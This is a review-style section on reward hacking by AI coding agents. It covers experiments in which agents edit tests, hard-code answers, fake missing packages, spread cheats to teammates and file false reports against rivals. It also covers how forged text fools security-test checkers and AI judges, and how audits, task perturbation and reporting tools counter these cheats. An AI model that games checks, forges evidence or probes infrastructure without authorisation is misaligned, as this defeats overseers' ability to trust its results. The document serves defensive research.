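In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, agents found a cheat for a whole benchmark within about four hours, and roughly 1,200 agents helped one another cheat (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

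Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied sharing in controlled conditions. The agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Luna, worked on ImpossibleBench problems, where one test is faulty and only a cheat can pass. Their instructions prohibited cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That is a drop from 25 attempts per successful cheat to about 1.

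The record gave the agents both a working method and a sign that cheating was acceptable, and Vaid tried to separate the two. When agents working alone saw a working cheat with no source, the number who cheated rose only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. In another experiment, 30 in 68 agents cheated after seeing no cheat but reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 in 68 of those who didn't read that sentence. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Both knowledge and apparent permission therefore seem to matter. In the earlier formula, m + a < s, the record lowers the model's reluctance, a, as well as the effort of finding a cheat.

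A cheat can still influence other agents after it is caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from an honest agent worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% did if the record labeled it "accepted".

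The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The effect may also depend on what agents share. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, ran a similar experiment with 420 teams and found a much smaller difference. Agents cheated 66.2% of the time when a teammate said it had cheated, 62.9% when the teammate said nothing, and 55.7% when the teammate said it had reported the problem. Agents already cheated often when the teammate said nothing, so a bad example had less room to raise the rate. A teammate's statement may also be less useful to an agent than accepted code it can imitate.

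Cheats that one model learned in training can spread to stronger models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models that learned to fool a test program, then showed their passing code to other models as examples when those models worked on different tasks. With code from a 14-billion-parameter model, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69 to 77% of its submissions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 52 to 85%, depending on the number of examples. GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1% of its submissions, but when it could see why a submission had failed and try again, it cheated on about 15 to 25% of the tasks it had first failed.

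Whether a cheat spreads or dies out depends partly on how hard the tasks are. Suppose each agent sees k passing solutions from the previous agent, and a small share x of them are cheats. The chance that one of the k is a cheat is about k × x. Let θ be the probability that an agent who sees one cheat produces another, and u the honest solve rate. Each attempt then yields about k × x × θ cheats and u honest passes, so the share of cheats among the next agent's passes is about x multiplied by

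R = k × θ ÷ u.

Cheats become more common from one agent to the next if R is above 1 and rarer if it is below 1. With five examples and θ at 10%, R is 0.63 on tasks that agents solve 80% of the time and 2 on tasks that they solve 25% of the time. Cheats spread more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to copy. On hard tasks, Hu and colleagues estimated R above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the copied code included comments that justified the cheat. These comments became more common and more persuasive over successive agents.

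In another experiment, an agent combined the work of one model trained to cheat and three ordinary coders. When at least one ordinary coder had also passed the tests, the final program almost never contained a cheat.

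## Ways to make cheating cost more than solving

Once a cheat has spread through training or between agents, reusing it takes almost no effort, so a checker that favored honest work at first may stop doing so. A designer can respond by raising the exploit cost, lowering the solve cost, or making a cheat less likely to be rewarded. Each response has drawbacks, which sometimes affect honest solvers too.

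### Evidence the solver can't write

A solver that writes everything the checker reads can write whatever the checker accepts. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) measured how much this matters in a system that tests web applications for security flaws. The system launches an attack, reads the application's response and decides whether the attack worked. Someone who controls part of the response can add text that makes a failed attack look successful. That person corresponds to the solver, and the decision step corresponds to the checker.

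The system had 15 fixed rules for confirming an attack. Fujiyama and Shamim forged a confirmation under nine of them. They failed with the other six, which relied on evidence outside the forger's control, such as a secret value generated for that run, a message to the tester's own server, or a record that the tester read back from the application's storage. Success depended on whether the forger's text reached the decision and whether the forger could know the decisive value. The number of things a rule looked for made no difference, since they forged a confirmation under a rule with a single threshold but failed with one that had 14 search terms.

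They then predicted from the source code which of 16 other rules they could forge, and all 16 predictions were right. Against the weaker forger they had first specified, 13 were right. For 10,925 rules from a public collection, the predictions were 99.9% accurate. A designer can therefore find this weakness by reading the checker's code before anyone attacks it.

To compare fixed rules with AI judges, they defined the smallest forging input. Take evidence x that checker A correctly rejects, and let x ⊕ p be the same evidence with the text p added. Then

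b*(x) = the length of the shortest p for which A accepts x ⊕ p.

A search gives only an upper limit on b*, because a cleverer forger might find a shorter forgery. The shortest forgeries found had median lengths of 3 to 22 characters for six versions of one rule, and 20 to 79 for four AI judges. In a separate test with a fixed set of forgeries, the rule failed once the forger controlled 2% of the response. Five of eight judges also failed, when the forger controlled a median of 50% of the response, and the other three almost never failed.

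Fixed rules are therefore not automatically harder to cheat than judges. But the difference between 2% and 50% matters less than it sounds, because half of a typical response was only about 157 characters, which a language model can write with almost no computation. The length of a forgery also doesn't measure how much work it took to discover.

Changing what the checker reads worked much better than changing how it decides. Under a new policy, the system confirmed an attack only if it had evidence of a kind the forger couldn't write, or if at least two of the weaker rules agreed. Across 1,932 forged cases, the forger's success rate fell from 97% to 0%.

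However, the system confirmed only 18% of genuine findings, down from 100%, because each had triggered only one rule. If an honest solver's pass rate fell that far, its solve cost would rise more than fivefold. Fujiyama and Shamim therefore added a third verdict, which sends unclear cases to a person. The system then loses no genuine findings and accepts no forgeries, but someone has to review 82% of the genuine findings and 97% of the forged ones.

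The judges in this study were small open models, and 84% of the evidence came from one application. The result also depends on the forger being an outsider. A hostile application would receive the secret value and the address of the tester's server as part of the test, and could then defeat every rule in the public collection. An AI agent working inside its test environment is more like the hostile application than the outsider, so a checker's secrets have to stay outside that environment.

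Developers who train coding agents also try to make cheating harder than solving the task. Before adding defenses, *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that agents edited the test files 2.4 to 19.4% of the time and read the project's version history, which can contain the solution, 4.6 to 20.5% of the time. It now withholds the tests until grading, undoes any changes to test files, and hides the history while the agent works.

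Such defenses can also block honest programs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes cases where this happened and warns that training treats a zero given by mistake as a real failure. It recommends blocks that the system can later re-evaluate.

### Changing the task without changing its logic

A checker can also test the same answer on a second version of the task. Helff and colleagues did this by renaming the trains in their puzzles, a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. The second version keeps every object's properties and relationships, so an answer that passes the first version but fails the second is a shortcut, such as a list of train names.

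Together, the models produced 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of the puzzles and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, so some of the additional computation may have gone into finding shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not gone through RLVR, produced none at any level. GPT-5 sometimes disguised a list as a rule by defining an eastbound train as one that has any of several individually named cars. A person might mistake this for a general rule, but it fails when the names change.

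In the training experiment with two identical models, this test was enough to keep the gap between reward and real performance near zero. It also adds no work to solving the task honestly, because the model doesn't have to write a second answer and an honest rule passes both versions unchanged.

The test catches only cheats that depend on whatever it changes. A solver could list the trains by their cars instead of their names, and that list would still work after the renaming. To catch this cheat, the checker would need new trains and the intended rule to label them.

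The sorting task has the same weakness. Adding 100 to every number in [3, 1, 2] gives [103, 101, 102], and every number in the correct output also rises by 100. The designer gets a new test without working out a new answer, and the three-entry table fails it. But if the change is predictable, a solver can get around it with a few more lines of code that subtract 100, look up the old answer and add 100 back.

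Helff and colleagues tested the method only on train puzzles. It should also work on other tasks with clear symmetries, but it's hard to think of a way to change an essay question without making some honest answers better or worse.

### How many passes to audit

A developer often has a stronger checker, such as a complete test suite or a human expert, that is too expensive to use on every answer. Using it on only some of the answers that pass the regular checker can still remove the advantage of cheating.

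Let R be the reward for a pass, s the solve cost and c the exploit cost. The developer audits each pass with probability a. A solver caught cheating loses R and pays a penalty L. An honest solver gains R − s, and a cheating solver gains R − c − a(R + L) on average. Honesty pays at least as well when

a(R + L) ≥ s − c.

Suppose R is 10, s is 6 and c is 1. Without audits, honest work gains 4 and cheating gains 9. The table shows how many passes the developer has to audit to remove the difference.

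| Penalty for a caught cheat | Audits needed if cheating costs 1 | Audits needed if cheating is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 25% | 30% |
| 40 | 10% | 12% |
| 90 | 5% | 6% |

The last column is useful because exploit costs are hard to estimate but can't fall below zero. If a developer makes a(R + L) at least as large as s, cheating costs at least as much as solving, even if somebody discovers an exploit that costs nothing to use.

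This assumes that audits are always right. If they catch a share q of the cheats and wrongly flag a share f of the honest answers, the condition becomes a(q − f)(R + L) ≥ s − c. With the judge described earlier, which missed 16.7% of cheats and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, the required audit rate at a penalty of 40 would rise from 10% to 12.7%. Wrong flags would reduce an honest solver's average gain of 4 by about 0.29.

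If honest work costs more than the reward, a solver that weighs the two will not attempt it. The most audits can do then is make cheating worse than doing nothing, which in this example takes an audit rate of 18% with a penalty of 40.

Models in training don't usually compare the cost of cheating with the cost of solving the task. Audits still matter during training because the training record alone can't expose cheating, but they work by changing which answers the algorithm reinforces. The choice of which passing answers to audit therefore matters as much as the number audited.

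### Which passes to audit during training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied this choice in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. It makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In their programming experiment, each group had 16 answers, and a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5.

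Suppose four answers in a group are cheats and the other twelve fail. The table shows what happens if an audit catches all four.

| Reward for each cheat | Group average | Cheats, relative to average | Failures, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Scoring a caught cheat as an ordinary failure only removes this group's encouragement to cheat. Scoring it −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it, discourages cheating as strongly as the group had encouraged it.

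A cheat also gains more when few other answers pass. In these runs, GRPO divided each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. If k of the 16 answers pass, a passing answer then has an advantage of

√(15 × (16 − k) ÷ (16 × k)).

This is 3.75 for a single pass, 1.68 for each of four passes and 0.56 for each of twelve. Li and colleagues therefore audit every pass in the groups with the fewest passes, then move to groups with more passes until the budget runs out.

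The test used a model with 4 billion parameters that was already cheating in 24% of its answers. The budget covered a third of all passes, and a caught cheat scored −2.5.

| Passes audited | Cheating rate in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual passes chosen at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |

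The last method also needed the fewest audits, about half as many as either random method, because the number of passes fell as cheating disappeared. The penalty mattered just as much as the choice of groups. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, 46% of late answers were still cheats if they scored caught cheats as ordinary failures, compared with 0.04% if they scored them −2.5.

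The method stopped working when too few passes were audited. Auditing 20% of passes suppressed cheating in both runs, but auditing 10% left it at 40% and 45%. Under the formula for a solver that weighs gains against losses, a larger penalty should make up for fewer audits. Li and colleagues tested this by auditing 10% of passes and scoring caught cheats at −11.5. Cheating fell to about 2% midway through the run, rose to 10% by the end, and reached 45% within ten steps of further training. This happened even though the average loss from cheating was 1.5 (10% of 15), more than the 1.2 (20% of 6) that had been enough with twice as many audits.

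Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains part of this. With that division, an answer's advantage in a group of 16 can't fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. Moya and colleagues note that audits are limited by their coverage and by the strength and accuracy of the correction.

On the Countdown-Code puzzles, Li and colleagues' method came within about two percentage points of the accuracy of auditing every pass, using 28% as many audits. Random audits also reduced cheating if each correction was scaled up to compensate for the unaudited passes. But models trained this way ended 6 to 12 points less accurate, apparently because a few large corrections make training more erratic.

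Both experiments used small models, lasted 40 steps and started after cheating had already appeared. The stronger checkers took few resources to run and were assumed to be reliable. A stronger checker with flaws would leave some cheats unpunished, and training would reinforce them.

### Letting the solver report a broken task

The cost of honestly solving a task depends partly on the checker's mistakes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 3,613 rejected answers to programming tasks whose tests could fail correct work. Of these, 706 (19.5%) passed when the faulty parts of the tests were ignored. Such mistakes increase the number of honest attempts needed for each pass but may not affect cheating, and if a task is impossible, honest work never passes.

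The solver is often best placed to notice a defect, and a way to report it would provide an honest alternative that takes little effort. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) describes how the lack of one contributed to the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents' evaluation included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the discussion on a communication channel the agents had improvised. OpenAI later listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns behind the incident.

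Giving the model an exit may also reduce cheating by ending a run before failures pile up. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified in three models a pattern of internal activity that strengthens as a task goes badly. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, it rose over the turns before the model cheated. Weakening it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but weakening it further led the model to read failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was just as present in honest failures as in cheating runs, so it can't fully explain cheating.

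Gomez tested a reporting tool with eight models on nine programming problems with faulty checkers. Some runs also included a written policy against editing the tests or hard-coding answers. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

| What the model received | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
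| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, only two of the eight models, both Gemini models, still cheated. The share of problems solved correctly did not fall (50.6% before and 52.5% after), and the cost per run did not detectably change. But the prompt that introduced the tool also included advice that reporting is always better than gaming the tests, which may explain some of the improvement.

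A reporting tool can also go unused. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, describes agents that had to get software running when a package it needed was unavailable. They could pass the tests only by faking the package or changing the tests. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in cheating.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
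|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool and Gomez's policy | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a rule against replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| Strict prompt with that rule, and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The agents may not have considered making a fake package cheating until a rule banned it, and even a rule didn't always prevent it. In an earlier experiment with a different agent system, one agent recalled a rule against fake packages and then made one anyway, calling it "the expected environment setup."

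Zero cheats in 16 runs is also consistent with a true cheating rate of up to 17%. When Matter added the most successful combination to Repo2Run, an existing system for setting up software, 13 of 16 runs still passed by cheating. The number fell to zero only after Matter replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which had put more emphasis on passing the tests, and removed a reminder that followed every step.

When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help on impossible tasks, the cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

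### Keeping false reports unprofitable

If solvers earn a reward for reporting broken tasks, they can cheat by reporting tasks that aren't broken. Suppose an accepted report earns 11, slightly more than the 10 for a pass, and takes 1 unit of effort to write. If a task takes 6 units of effort to solve, honest work gains 4, so a false report gains more if judges accept it more than 45% of the time. If a task takes 9.5 units, honest work gains only 0.5, and a false report gains more if judges accept it more than 14% of the time. Judges will also find it most difficult to tell whether a report is true when the task is hard.

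A penalty of 10 for rejected reports would raise the 14% threshold to 55%. But an honest solver that thought its report had an even chance of acceptance would then expect to lose 0.5 by filing it, so it might not file it.

A better approach is to require reports that are easy to check. If a file is missing, the solver can name it and a program can look for it. If the checker is exploitable, the solver can submit two answers that both fail to do the task, only one of which passes. The two should differ only in the exploit. Judges can settle the less obvious claims, and a person can decide the hardest.

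The developer can also ask the solver for the probability, p, that its report will be accepted, and grade this forecast with the Brier score. The score is (p − 1)² if the judges accept the report and p² if they reject it, and lower is better. If the report is rejected, a solver that stated 90% scores 0.81, while one that stated 20% scores 0.04. A solver gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, so it has no reason to exaggerate. But it can avoid bad scores by never filing a report. The developer therefore also needs to include some tasks known to be broken, to count missing reports, and some hard but sound tasks, to count false ones.

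The experiments so far give limited evidence about false reports. In Gomez's study, 153 of 154 reports correctly described the fault, but every task that came with the reporting tool was faulty, so the study couldn't show how often models would report a sound task. Matter included a task that agents could complete, and no agent reported it. Neither study rewarded models for filing reports. False reports may be more common when agents compete, and Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt (2026) in which misaligned agents used them to eliminate rivals.

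### Can repairs keep up with stronger solvers?

A more general objection is that patching checkers will fail in the long run. People fix the flaws they know about, while training searches for new ones with ever more computation. Longer and more complex tasks also allow more actions, and therefore more ways to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, had procedures for removing leaked solutions from its training tasks, but later found many ways to cheat that those procedures did not cover.

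Developers can automate the repairs by having one model attack a checker and another repair it, so that the defense also improves with more computation. This speeds up repairs, but the repairing model still needs information about which answers the developer would consider cheating. Reliable human judgments about this are scarce, and a solver can generate new cheats without limit.

Another reply is that a checker only has to keep cheating more costly than honest work, not make it impossible. Stronger models also solve tasks at lower cost, and if a new model cuts both costs to a tenth, their ratio stays the same. The objection therefore succeeds only if the cost of cheating falls faster than the cost of solving. Moving the decisive evidence out of the solver's reach also blocks a whole class of cheats, including those nobody has found yet, for as long as the separation holds.

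Gomez argues that reporting has an advantage over containment, because a more capable agent finds more faults and so has more to report. This holds only if the agent tends to report faults rather than exploit them. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with the reporting tool alone than with nothing extra. Training can also weaken the tendency to report. According to Gomez, OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the model in the Hugging Face incident had rewarded unauthorized probing of infrastructure, and that such probing increased during the run.
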